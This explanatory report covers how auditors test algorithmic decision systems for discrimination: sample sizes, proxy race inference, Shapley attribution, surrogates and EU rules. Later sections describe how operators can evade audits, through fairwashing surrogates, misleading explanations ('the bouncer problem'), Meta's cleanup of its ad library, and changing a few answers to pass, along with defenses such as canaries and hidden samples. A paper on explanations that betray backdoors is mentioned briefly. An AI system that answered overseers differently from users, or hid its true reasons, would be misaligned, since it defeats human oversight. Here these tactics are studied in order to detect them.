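Medical researchers use this formula to compare two tests on the same patients, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*. Testing the 215 pairs takes 430 queries, compared with 1,710 for two separate groups.

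Separate groups need more cases than matched pairs because applicants differ in ways such as experience and education, which can hide the effect of gender and which matching removes. If the auditor paired each man with an unrelated woman, the tool would give them different answers in 39.6 percent of pairs. The formula would then require about 860 pairs, so pairing would not reduce the number of cases needed.

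The savings also depend on how the disagreements divide. If 7 percent of pairs favor the man and 3 percent favor the woman, the auditor needs about 490 pairs. Random answers from a language model increase the number of pairs needed, because they add disagreements in both directions. In the résumé test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers within 5.8 percent of pairs, with a gap of 2.1 percentage points. About 1,000 pairs would have been enough to detect that gap, but the researchers used 24,024, which also let them detect much smaller gaps.

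### Small minorities and intersections

Auditors who work from past decisions cannot add members to a small group. Suppose the rates are again 30 percent for the majority and 24 percent for the minority, in a file of 2,000 applicants that includes 100 from the minority. The chance of detecting the gap is only about 28 percent, even though the file contains more people than the two samples of 855 combined. An unlimited number of majority applicants would raise that chance only to 29 percent. If the auditor can choose whom to sample, Singh and colleagues recommend dividing the sample in proportion to how much the decisions vary in each group, which here means taking almost equal numbers from the two.

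Combining attributes makes the groups smaller still. With n yes-or-no attributes there are 2ⁿ groups, and *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) warns that a European audit may have to cover several thousand groups. Two sexes, six ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status make 96. If each group needs 855 people, the auditor would need more than 82,000 people, evenly spread across the groups.

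She would also make many more comparisons. If she tests 95 groups against the remaining one at the 5 percent level, she should expect about five false alarms even if the system is fair. A common remedy is to divide the 5 percent by the number of comparisons, but this raises the required sample to about 2,000 people per group. Cen and Alur add that reusing data in later audits makes the error rates unreliable, and that the problem gets worse when earlier results determine how many tests the auditor runs.

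Real datasets fall far short of these numbers. In the simulations for *KAISEN* (2026), a fairness benchmark for clinical risk models, an auditor with 8,000 patients per group had a 73 percent chance of detecting a 5-point disparity. None of the benchmark's 78 subgroups was that large. The median subgroup had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

Some groups are too small to provide statistically significant evidence. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for different group sizes. For example, if a system rejects 70 percent of all applicants, it will reject all eight members of a group by chance 5.8 percent of the time, so an auditor who finds this result cannot report a disparity at the 5 percent level. She can still examine the eight cases individually.

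### What incomplete or altered data does to an audit

Having enough records does not help if the operator has removed or changed too much of their content. For their simulated audits, Zaccour and colleagues used two public US datasets. One covers 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia, and the model predicts who will reoffend within three years. The other covers 221,702 people with low incomes in New York State, and the model predicts who has public health insurance. In each case, the auditor wanted to know whether the model treated Black and white people differently. (The health dataset combined Black and Native American people in one group.)

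The researchers trained each model on 70 percent of the records, kept 30 percent for the audit, and repeated this for 100 random splits. The results on the complete audit data gave a baseline interval. Both models had fairly small racial disparities, so the researchers also created versions with large ones by reassigning 95 percent of the people with positive predictions to the disadvantaged group.

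They compared three kinds of access an auditor might have. She might receive only each group's totals of correct and incorrect predictions. She might receive a record for every person, with either the model's predictions or the right to query the model. Or she might receive the records without predictions and have to train her own copy of the model from a description of its type and settings.

Finally, they degraded the data in five ways. They reduced the number of records, removed whole inputs, deleted some values for the disadvantaged group, added privacy noise to the totals, and replaced the real records with synthetic ones. The table shows the percentage of estimates that stayed within the baseline interval for an auditor who has individual records and predictions.

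| Change to the data | Reoffending, small gap | Reoffending, large gap | Health, small gap | Health, large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of records removed | 72% | 65% | 70% | 64% |
| Six inputs removed | 92% | under 1% | 5% | under 1% |
| 5% of values missing for the disadvantaged group | 73% | under 1% | 50% | 5% |
| Synthetic records, best generator | 7% | under 1% | 7% | under 1% |

An estimate outside the interval may still lead to the right conclusion, especially if the gap is large. Small samples were most likely to mislead when the gap was small. The reoffending model disadvantaged Black people, with a true gap of −0.07, but white people appeared to be the disadvantaged group in over 10 percent of samples of 1,000 and 25 percent of samples of 500. By the usual formula, sampling error alone would reverse the result in roughly 1 percent of samples of 1,000 and 5 percent of samples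 of 500. The simulated rates are probably higher because the researchers also resampled the data and trained a new model for each division, whereas a real auditor examines one fixed model.

The auditor who trained her own copy did about as well with the same number of audit records, but she had to use 70 percent of her data for training. In the reoffending case, she would have needed about 160 percent more data for an average of 90 percent of her estimates to fall within the baseline interval.

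Missing inputs do no harm if the operator supplies predictions made from the complete records, but they matter if the auditor has to run the incomplete records through the model or train a copy of the model on them. In those cases, the auditor could safely lose a few unimportant inputs, but tended to underestimate large disparities when an important one was missing. Auditors may not know that an input is missing, since operators often don't disclose the full list.

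To simulate missing values, the researchers deleted entries from the five most important inputs, for the disadvantaged group only. This made the small gaps look larger and the large gaps look slightly smaller. An auditor can at least detect this problem by comparing how complete the records are for each group.

### Privacy noise and synthetic records

The totals were much more reliable. The researchers protected them with differential privacy, which adds random noise to make it hard to tell from the published figures whether a particular person's record is included. Lowering a setting called epsilon (ε) adds more noise and strengthens the protection. In the version they used, the average change to each count is 1/ε, which is 2 people at ε = 0.5 and 20 people at ε = 0.05. A change of 2 people is 0.5% of a count of 400 but 40% of a count of 5.

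With more than 5,000 records, Zaccour and colleagues judged the results reliable even at ε = 0.05. With 1,000 records, they judged that ε had to be at least about 0.5. An operator could therefore publish useful totals for large groups at little risk to anyone's privacy. The noise most distorts the figures for small intersectional groups, whose members may most need protection. The auditor should ask for ε and the group sizes, because she cannot judge the error without them.

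Synthetic records performed worst. A program generates them with statistical patterns similar to those in the real records, so the operator can release detailed data without exposing real people. Zaccour and colleagues tried four such programs. Data from all four understated the disparities, and data from one, PrivBayes, made treatment look equal even when the real gap was large. An operator who releases synthetic data in good faith could therefore still conceal discrimination from the auditor.

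These experiments assumed that the auditor knew each person's race and true outcome, and they compared only two groups at a time. They also tested each problem separately, although a real dataset may have several at once.

### When nobody recorded ethnicity

Many operators do not record the protected attribute. US lenders, for example, generally may not ask about race except for mortgages. Auditors often infer it from names and addresses instead. The most common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines two kinds of census data. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula for the probability that someone with surname s living in place g belongs to group r:

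P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / (the same product, summed over all groups)

Suppose 40 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 percent are white, and a neighborhood is home to 0.04 percent of all Black people and 0.01 percent of all white people. The probability that a resident with this surname is Black is (0.4 × 0.04) / (0.4 × 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.01), or 73 percent. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group, an assumption that fails when relatives live near each other.

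Wrong labels usually make the groups look more alike than they are. If a quarter of the people in each inferred group really belong to the other, selection rates of 30 and 24 percent will appear as 28.5 and 25.5 percent. The gap falls from 6 points to 3, and the auditor needs about 3,400 people per group to detect it instead of 855.

The errors can also exaggerate a gap. Xin and colleagues used the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race, then inferred each voter's race from their first name, surname and address. Of the people the method labeled Black, 74 percent had described themselves as Black. It labeled almost a third of the Black voters white. The researchers then assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code.

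Based on the voters' own answers about race, Black drivers paid $2.66 a month more than white drivers. Mislabeling alone would have reduced this gap to $1.71, but it was $3.42 when race was inferred. The inference method relies partly on where people live, so it is more likely to label someone Black in a mostly Black area, and premiums also vary by area. For Asian and Hispanic drivers, the inferred gap was smaller than the real one. Prices in this dataset depended only on ZIP code, age and gender, so the distortion may be weaker for decisions less closely tied to location.

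An auditor can instead keep the probabilities and count the person in the example as 73 percent Black and 27 percent white. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, found that this estimate is also biased if the outcome is still related to race among people with the same inferred probability. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a measurement system that uses such probabilities and warns that their errors can carry over into the final result. Xin and colleagues cite later work showing that inferred race can generally establish only a range of possible values for a disparity. For a more precise answer, the auditor needs self-reported race for at least a sample of the cases.

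### European rules on collecting sensitive data

In the EU, an operator that wants to ask people about their ethnicity needs a specific legal justification. Data protection law treats ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation as special categories of data and generally forbids processing them. The AI Act originally made an exception for checking bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems, usually the vendors. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced this exception with a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers (the agencies and companies that use the systems) and AI systems outside the high-risk category.

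The permission applies only where the processing is strictly necessary, and on six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy.
- Only authorized people have access, and the organization documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
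- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The findings on synthetic records would help an operator meet the first condition. The fourth hinders third-party audits, because an operator apparently cannot rely on this article to give an outside auditor individual records that include ethnicity. The operator could still share totals for each group. Deleting the records may also prevent a later auditor from repeating the check.

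The article allows the newly covered organizations to check for bias but does not require them to. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) objected to this approach while the amendment was still a proposal. It argued that the law should place stronger duties on developers and users of AI, and that easier processing of sensitive data is especially dangerous for groups who already face discrimination. A welfare office that never asks about ethnicity avoids that danger but cannot directly measure whether its system discriminates by ethnicity.

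### Choosing queries as the answers come in

An auditor who pays for each query, or has only a limited number, can use adaptive querying to reduce how many are needed. Hartmann and colleagues developed a method for estimating how much better a model ranks cases from one group than from another, measured as a difference in AUROC.

1. The auditor queries a small, balanced set of cases.
2. She trains two small imitation models that both approximately reproduce the answers so far. One makes the gap between the groups as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible.
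3. She queries the cases on which the two imitations disagree most.
4. She repeats the process until the two gaps are close together, and reports the midpoint.

The researchers tested the method on a hate speech detector that they had deliberately biased, and on GPT-4.1-mini, which had to work out people's occupations from short biographies. They compared the method with stratified sampling, which draws cases at random from each group. The table gives the number of queries each method needed to bring its average error below a given level.

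| Audited model | Average error | Adaptive queries | Stratified sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech detector | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate speech detector | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

Choosing the queries accounts for only part of the savings. When the researchers used the imitation models with a stratified sample, they needed 457 queries for the hate speech detector and 512 for GPT-4.1-mini to reach an error of 0.02. The method is a poor choice for very small audits, because on GPT-4.1-mini it was less accurate than ordinary sampling for roughly the first 100 queries.

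The method depends on imitations that can reproduce the audited model's scores well enough. In the test on GPT-4.1-mini, which is much larger than the imitations and has a different design, the true gap fell outside the calculated interval more often. Hartmann and colleagues therefore advise against treating the interval as a guarantee when the models differ this much. Training the imitations repeatedly also takes considerable computing power, which small organizations may not have.

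The auditor must start with a large pool of cases for which she already knows the correct answer and each person's group. Both test pools contained about 50,000 texts. The method reduces queries to the model but not the work of labeling the pool. In a fraud audit, each label would require an investigation.

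## Working out reasons from outputs

An auditor who has found a reliable gap in outcomes between two groups still doesn't know which inputs produce it. If she can submit queries, she can vary the inputs and record how the outputs change. She can also fit a simpler model to the system's outputs and examine that model, or compare the reasons the operator gives to different people.

### Measuring an input's influence

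In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick imagine a moving company whose hiring software receives each applicant's gender and lifting ability. Men can lift more on average and get hired more often, so gender correlates with the decisions whether or not the software uses it. To find out whether it does, an analyst replaces every woman's recorded gender with a random value, and the share of women hired stays the same. When she randomizes the women's lifting ability instead, more women get hired. She concludes that the software relies on lifting ability, not gender, which may matter legally because a moving company can defend a lifting requirement.

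The method compares a quantity Q before and after the change:

influence of input i = Q(real cases) − Q(the same cases with input i drawn at random)

Q can be the share of women hired, the decision on one person, or the gap between two groups. The random values come from real cases, so the auditor needs a file of such cases as well as the right to submit queries.

If Q is the gap in flag rates between two groups, this method can identify a proxy. In the postcode example, drawing every claimant's postcode at random gives groups A and B the same mix of postcodes, and the gap falls from 19 points to zero. Drawing income changes or missing documents at random leaves the gap at 19 points, because both are equally common in the two groups. The postcode therefore accounts for the whole gap, and the auditor can show this without a causal graph.

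### Sharing the credit between two inputs

Changing one input at a time can miss the effect of inputs that work together. Suppose a system approves only people who are both old and rich. A young, poor applicant would still be refused if only her age or only her wealth changed. If half the population is old and, independently, half is rich, drawing both inputs at random from the population would get her approved 25 percent of the time. The two inputs therefore have a joint influence of 0.25, although neither has any influence alone.

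The game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 to divide joint earnings among partners. Auditors can use it to divide a combined effect among the inputs that produce it. The auditor randomizes the inputs one after another, records how much each adds to the effect, and averages each input's contribution over every possible order.

| Order of changes | Added by age | Added by income |
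|---|---|---|
| Age, then income | 0 | 0.25 |
| Income, then age | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Combinations like this are common. When Datta and colleagues tested a model trained on US census data, more than half of the 19,537 people they examined had no single input that could change their result.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation to calculate because the number of input combinations doubles with each additional input, and 20 inputs give more than a million. Auditors usually estimate them from a sample. Datta and colleagues used 37,000 samples for each influence measure, enough to keep the error below 0.01 with at least 95 percent probability. The researchers who audited Italian car insurance submitted only 2,160 profiles, so they could not have measured influence this precisely.

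### How proxies blur the answer

Decisions can correlate closely with an input that has no influence on them. Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree (a model that sorts people through a series of questions) to predict income, with and without gender as an input. Removing gender reduced its influence from 0.023 to zero, but the gap between men and women rose from 0.302 to 0.377. Other inputs, such as marital status, still carried information about gender.

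Whether such an attribute gets any credit depends on how the auditor calculates the Shapley values. She can set an input to a given value while drawing the others independently, or look only at people who have that value. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and she wants to explain the score of a group B claimant in postcode 4100. For simplicity, she averages over income changes and missing documents.

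| What the auditor fixes | Chance of a flag if she sets the value | Chance of a flag among people with that value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Group B | 19.3% | 28.8% |
| Postcode 4100 | 44% | 44% |
| Both | 44% | 44% |

If she sets the values herself, ethnicity gets zero and the postcode gets all 24.7 points. If she uses real members of each group, ethnicity adds 9.5 points when it comes before the postcode and nothing when it comes after. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 4.75 points, and the postcode gets the other 19.95. Both calculations are correct. Ethnicity gets zero in the first because the rule never uses it, and 4.75 points in the second because it helps predict who gets flagged.

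Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for setting the values. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice between setting the values and looking at people with similar values depends on the purpose. They built a model that predicted deaths without using body mass index. The method of looking at people with similar values still assigned body mass index some importance, because it correlates with inputs such as waist size. They suggest that this could help reveal a model that depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute its developers excluded. But they prefer setting the values for explaining loan refusals. Changing the inputs that this method ranked highest reduced applicants' predicted risk of default much more than changing those the other method ranked highest.

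Each calculation has a practical drawback. Looking at real people requires a model of how the inputs relate to one another, while setting values can produce combinations unlike any real person (*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, 2020). Sarpong and Commey's *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states that the two calculations agree only if the inputs are independent. It also cites a comparison of six explanation methods in which the median correlation between two methods' rankings of the inputs, for the same prediction, was below 0.5. An auditor who reports that ethnicity had "zero importance" should therefore say how she calculated it.

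### Fitting a readable model to the answers

An auditor can also train a surrogate, a model that imitates a system's answers. If the surrogate is simple enough to read, such as a weighted sum or a short decision tree, it can help the auditor find reasons for the system's decisions. Some surrogates imitate the whole system, while the method LIME explains a single decision by fitting a surrogate to the system's answers on slightly altered copies of that case.

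The usual measure of a surrogate's quality is fidelity, the share of test cases in which it gives the same answer as the system. But a high average can hide failures in a small group. Suppose a surrogate matches a lender's decisions on 9,800 of 10,000 applications, a fidelity of 98 percent. If 150 of the 200 mismatches fall among the 300 minority applicants, the surrogate matches the lender's decisions for only half of that group, compared with 99.5 percent of everyone else. It could miss a rule that harms the minority. Rare decisions cause a similar problem. If a system flags 2 percent of claims, a surrogate that never flags any also has a fidelity of 98 percent.

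Reporting fidelity separately for each group and each decision would reveal both problems, but it would not show that the surrogate reaches its answers for the same reasons as the system. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) compares several imitations of Amazon's product recommendation system, including one built by the news organization The Markup. They were similarly accurate, but Shapley-based explanations of two of them contradicted each other. An auditor who had built only one of those two would not have known that a similarly accurate imitation led to a different explanation.

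An operator can make a system look fairer than it is by choosing a surrogate that matches the system well but treats groups more equally. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on this practice, called fairwashing. A large difference between groups in how closely the surrogate matches the system can be a warning sign, but any imperfect surrogate will have some difference.

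Researchers can check whether surrogates recover real reasons by testing them on a system whose faults are already known. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model queries medical risk models without being told about the flaws planted in them. It must return a readable formula and a list of specific problems, such as a patient group with distorted predictions, an input whose effect contradicts medical knowledge, or a sudden jump at a certain value. An auditor could check each listed problem with new queries to the original model.

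### The bouncer problem

Operators often give people reasons for decisions, sometimes because the law requires it. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare an online service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin color but blames their shoes. The person turned away knows what shoes she is wearing and that she didn't get in, so the reason sounds plausible.

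A service can automate this lie in three steps:

1. It makes its decision using a forbidden input.
2. It builds another model that ignores the forbidden input but gives the same decision for this person.
3. It sends her an explanation of that other model.

Le Merrer and Trédan give the example of a club that admits disguised guests under 60 and turns away older ones. It tells a 62-year-old that it refuses people in disguise, and a 49-year-old that it admits them. Neither explanation mentions age, and each fits what happened to the person who received it. The researchers prove that no one can ever detect this trick from a single explanation. Exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules based only on permitted inputs would produce the same decision, so the operator can easily find one.

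An auditor can detect that an explanation conceals a forbidden input by finding two people with identical permitted inputs and different decisions, which Le Merrer and Trédan call an incoherent pair. No rule that uses only permitted inputs can produce such a pair, and every system that uses a forbidden input has at least one. In practice, the auditor must also rule out random answers, a system update between the queries, and a permitted input she doesn't know about.

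To see how hard such pairs are to find, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers, each described by 24 inputs. They took 50 customers they had not used in training and gave each one the protected characteristics of each of the other 49. The table shows how often this changed the credit decision, and how many pairs an auditor would have to test for a 99 percent chance of finding at least one change.

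| Characteristics swapped | Decisions changed | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 4.25% | 107 |
| Foreign worker status | 2.27% | 201 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 |

The paper gives higher numbers, from 160 to 2,555, but these correspond to 99.9 percent rather than the stated 99 percent. The rates varied widely among the 30 networks, so exposing some of them would take far more pairs. A service that limits or blocks repeated queries could stop the search early.

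Real customers who pool their letters will rarely find two people with the same values for every permitted input. They need to match on fewer inputs if the operator states a general rule. For example, if a lender says it refuses everyone on a temporary contract, one successful applicant on a temporary contract is enough to contradict it. The same applicant would not contradict a lender that said only that the contract was "a main factor". An auditor could therefore ask for explanations in the form of rules that are supposed to hold for everyone.

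Even a perfect search would find no incoherent pair in the postcode example if the law permits the use of postcodes, because the rule never uses ethnicity.

### True reasons that leave something out

An operator can also mislead people without lying. A claimant in postcode 4100 whose income has changed gets 4 points and a flag. She would have only 2 points if her income had not changed, or if she lived elsewhere. The office can truthfully tell her that the income change caused the flag without mentioning the postcode.

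Hinns and colleagues studied this problem in explanations that tell people what would have changed a decision. In their fictional example, a lender tells a woman that she would have got a loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have got the loan if she had been a man.

They then simulated an operator that hid any explanation involving sex, relationship or marital status, but claimed to choose the explanation that changed the fewest inputs. The auditor had the operator's code and could generate the alternatives herself. She found nothing wrong in the first 10 cases, but in the first 100 she found 8 in which a better explanation existed. When the operator instead claimed to choose the explanation closest to the person's real details, 10 cases were enough to expose it, because that criterion produced fewer ties.

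Chance also makes selection harder to detect. The program that generated the explanations was partly random. In 25 of 100 comparisons, runs that avoided sensitive inputs changed fewer inputs on average than unrestricted runs. Hinns and colleagues conclude that detection is practically infeasible for people who have only the explanations, even if they pool them. They recommend that operators fix and document the whole procedure so that others can reproduce it, although an operator could still leave out alternatives it had tried.

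Explanations written by language models need similar caution. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) calls them "useful traces, not certificates". Its tests were good at detecting explanations with no basis in the input but worse at checking whether the cited text supported the decision. Determining whether that text had caused the decision remained an open problem.

### What the evidence can prove

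The weakest claim an auditor can make is that a particular input changed a particular output. One matched pair is enough to support it, with repeats if the outputs vary. For the claimant with the income change, changing her postcode from 4100 to another removes the flag. This shows that the postcode made a difference in her case, but not that it was the only reason or that it affects many other claimants.

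To claim that the postcode drives flags in general, the auditor needs influence measurements or matched pairs from a sample that resembles the office's real claimants. She can use a surrogate to choose which inputs to test, but she should confirm the result on the system itself. Even then, she has not shown that the postcode's effect is unlawful. Datta and colleagues point out that colleges widely use standardized test scores for admissions even though the scores may be proxies for protected attributes, and that their method can't determine whether a proxy is acceptable.

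Neither kind of evidence proves that the operator intended the effect. A training program may have given the postcode a high weight because of past investigations, without anyone deciding that it should. To show intent, an investigator needs design documents, internal messages, earlier test results or testimony. An operator's false explanation may be grounds for demanding these, but a faulty explanation tool could also have produced it.

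Courts may also treat direct tests and surrogates differently. Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, examine both under French law. If a flight search site promises to sort by price, one expensive flight listed above a cheaper one shows that it broke its promise, and anyone can repeat the search by hand. Le Merrer and colleagues expect such a result to carry the same weight as evidence collected manually, provided the court admits it. Conclusions from a surrogate are easier to challenge because they depend on the imitation being accurate. When the paper was written, no court had ruled on how much weight such conclusions deserve. In either case, a judge may disagree with how the auditor translated the law into a test.

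A court would need the exact queries and answers, the dates and system versions, and enough detail for another expert to repeat the test. An agency that can demand internal records could start an investigation with less, such as a surrogate model that gives postcode an unexpectedly high weight. Proof of intent would matter more in the United States if courts accepted the Justice Department's view that liability for unequal effects alone is unconstitutional. An auditor who had traced a gap in hiring rates to applicants' postcodes might then also need a memo showing that the employer chose to use postcodes because of who lived there.

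## Stopping the operator from answering the auditor differently

An auditor who measures a gap, or traces it to an input, assumes that the system treats her cases like everyone else's. But an operator that recognizes her queries can send them to a more lenient version of the system, or edit the answers before returning them. If she works from past decisions, the operator can pick a sample that makes the system look fair. She may be unable to detect this from the answers alone. Goyal and colleagues' simulated auditors did no better than chance at spotting false yes-or-no answers.

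The difference can also be accidental. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2020 study of polarization on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice, and shared data whose errors undermined published research.

### Meta's ad library

In 2024, scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, including fake celebrity endorsements made with AI, upset Japanese regulators. Meta, which owns both platforms, lets anyone search their ads by keyword in a public database called the Ad Library. Reuters (2025) reviewed internal documents showing that Meta knew the regulators were using these searches as a "simple test" of how well it dealt with scams. The company feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser.

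Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find scam ads. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. According to the documents, they wanted to keep regulators, reporters and other investigators from finding such ads. A few months later, the staff reported finding fewer than 100 in a week, and none in the last four days. Japan did not impose the identity checks. Meta added the method to a "general global playbook" for other markets, including the United States and Europe.

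A Meta spokesperson told Reuters that this was not misleading, because the company removes the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. The deletions did remove some real scams, but they also made the search results unrepresentative of the ads as a whole, because Meta had cleaned up the part it expected regulators to look at. To find out how common scam ads were, a regulator would have needed a random sample of all ads, or at least keywords that Meta could not predict. Taiwan has built its own AI system to scan ads on the platform and a portal where people can report fraud, so it has other evidence to compare with the library.

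In December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's failure to protect users from scam ads violates the EU's Digital Services Act. Smalley (2026), in *European Commission*, reports that the Commission focused on how Meta assessed and reduced the risk. Meta can respond before the final decision.

### How few false answers can hide a gap

In a declared audit, the operator knows exactly which cases the auditor will check. Godinot and colleagues calculate how many answers it would have to change to pass. Suppose the rules allow a gap of ε between two groups' rates, and the true gap among the audited cases is d. Changing one answer shifts that person's group's rate by 1 divided by the size of the group, so changes in the smaller group have more effect. If the smaller group has n_min members, the operator must change at least this many answers, rounded up:

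m = (|d| − ε) × n_min

With 400 queries divided equally between two groups, an operator can hide 1 percentage point of disparity by changing 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers. To reduce a 19-point gap to a 5-point limit, the welfare office would need to change 0.14 × 200 = 28 answers, or 7 percent of the total. If only 40 of the 400 claims came from the smaller group, changing 6 of that group's answers could be enough.

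### Test cases with known answers

One defense is to include canaries, which are test cases whose true output the auditor already knows. She can get this output by submitting the cases beforehand as an ordinary user. If the operator then returns a different answer for even one canary, she has caught the manipulation. Godinot and colleagues also suggest paying people to label the cases, but people can only say what the answer should be, so an error by the system would look like manipulation.

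The probability of catching the operator is:

P = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

- m/n is the share of the n audit answers that the operator changes, and so the chance that it changes any particular canary.
- q is the probability that the operator fails to recognize a canary. It will leave alone any that it does recognize.
- k is the number of canaries. The term in brackets is the chance that one canary misses the manipulation, so raising it to the power k gives the chance that they all miss it.

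Suppose q is 0.8 and the welfare office changes 28 of its 400 answers. The auditor would detect this 25 percent of the time with five canaries and 94 percent of the time with 50. If the office changed only two answers, the auditor would detect it 18 percent of the time, even with 50 canaries.

The formula assumes that the operator is equally likely to change any answer. If one group is much smaller, the operator can save effort by changing mostly that group's answers, so an auditor should do better by taking more of her canaries from that group.

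### Hiding the sample in a larger pool

Because canaries are hard to obtain, Godinot and colleagues also propose hiding which cases the auditor will check. They use private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading an entry in somebody else's database without revealing which entry it is.

1. The auditor and the operator agree on a large pool of cases. Either can propose it, and the other can ask for additions or deletions until it resembles the real population.
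2. The operator runs its system on the whole pool and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a digest, a short string computed from the table, which commits it to those answers.
3. The auditor draws a random sample from the pool and adds her canaries.
4. For each case, she sends an encrypted list with a 1 in the position she wants and a 0 in every other. The operator multiplies this list by its table without being able to read the list, and returns the encrypted result.
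5. She decrypts the result. The zeros have canceled out everything except the answer she wanted. A further proof lets her check that the operator used the table it had committed to.
6. She calculates the gap and checks the canaries.

The auditor sees no more answers than in a declared audit of the same size, which should make the method more acceptable to an operator with trade secrets. The method is also fast, taking about 0.12 seconds per retrieval with a table of one gibibyte.

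An operator that doesn't know which answers the auditor will read has to change answers throughout the pool. It also needs a safety margin, because the gap in a random sample may be larger than the gap in the pool. If the smaller group has N_min members in the pool and n_min in the sample, the operator can pass with a probability of at least 1 − δ by making this many changes:

M = (|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

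The square root is the safety margin. The theorem proves that M changes are enough to pass, but the operator may need fewer, and the auditor may not detect the changes.

A larger pool does not by itself make detection more likely. If the pool doubles, the operator has to change twice as many answers, but the share of answers changed stays the same, and the canaries' chance of detecting the changes depends on that share. Hiding the sample therefore improves detection only to the extent that it forces the operator to leave a margin.

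### How much the protocol improves detection

Godinot and colleagues trained models on three datasets: credit card defaults, the COMPAS records from Broward County, and HateDay, a collection of Twitter posts for studying hate speech. They set the permitted gap at half of each model's real gap, so the operator had to hide the other half. They calculated how many answers the operator would change and put that number into the canary formula. The table gives the probability of detection with 50 canaries.

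| Dataset and attribute | Smaller group's share of pool | Real gap (points) | Declared audit | Hidden sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card, gender | 40% | 2.8 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit card, education | 18% | 4.4 | 15% | 27% |
| Credit card, marriage | 46% | 0.9 | 8% | 15% |
| Credit card, age | 37% | 2.7 | 18% | 33% |
| COMPAS, gender | 19% | 14.8 | 44% | 68% |
| COMPAS, race | 34% | 16.4 | 68% | 90% |
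| HateDay, language | 8% | 0.8 | 2% | 3% |

Hiding the sample often nearly doubled the probability of detection, but largely because of how the researchers counted the changes. In all seven cases, the safety margin was larger than the permitted gap, so no number of changes could satisfy the theorem. The researchers instead assumed that the operator would remove the whole gap when the sample was hidden, whereas it removed only half in the declared audit. The operator therefore changed about twice the share of answers when the sample was hidden.

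A real operator might make fewer changes and accept a greater risk of failing the audit. For COMPAS and race, removing the whole gap takes 156 changes in a pool of 2,778. By the usual formula for sampling error, about 94 changes would give the operator an 80 percent chance of passing. Fifty canaries would then catch the operator about 75 percent of the time, only slightly better than the 68 percent in a declared audit.

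Small groups make changed answers hard to detect in both kinds of audit. In the HateDay data, the operator could remove the whole gap by changing 26 of 36,450 answers, and an audit with 50 canaries would almost always miss those changes. Godinot and colleagues suggest sampling more evenly from the groups. The number of canaries matters at least as much as hiding the sample. With only five canaries, the probability of detection for COMPAS and race falls to 11 percent in a declared audit and 21 percent with a hidden sample.

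### Other ways to check the answers

The protocol stops the operator from changing its table after the auditor chooses her sample. But only the canaries can show whether the answers in the table came from the system the public uses. Other defenses provide different evidence, and most need the operator's help.

| Defense | What it can show | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared queries | How the system treats an ordinary user | Nobody's, if the service is open to the public |
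| Prior knowledge | That the official answers are implausible | A source of reliable labels |
| Second data source | That the official answers conflict with other evidence | Users or another agency |
| Auditor-chosen sample | That the operator did not pick the records | The operator, which must list all its cases |
| Commitment | That the model or answers have not changed since a certain date | The operator |
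| Zero-knowledge proof | That the committed model produced the result | The operator, which must generate the proof |
| Secure hardware | Which model and settings processed a case | The operator and the chip's manufacturer |

The auditor can use undeclared queries by first submitting cases as an ordinary customer, then including the same cases in the official audit and comparing the answers. If the answers differ, and she has ruled out random variation and system updates, she has direct evidence that the operator treats the audit differently. This is practical for an insurance website but much harder for a welfare office, where she would have to file false claims.

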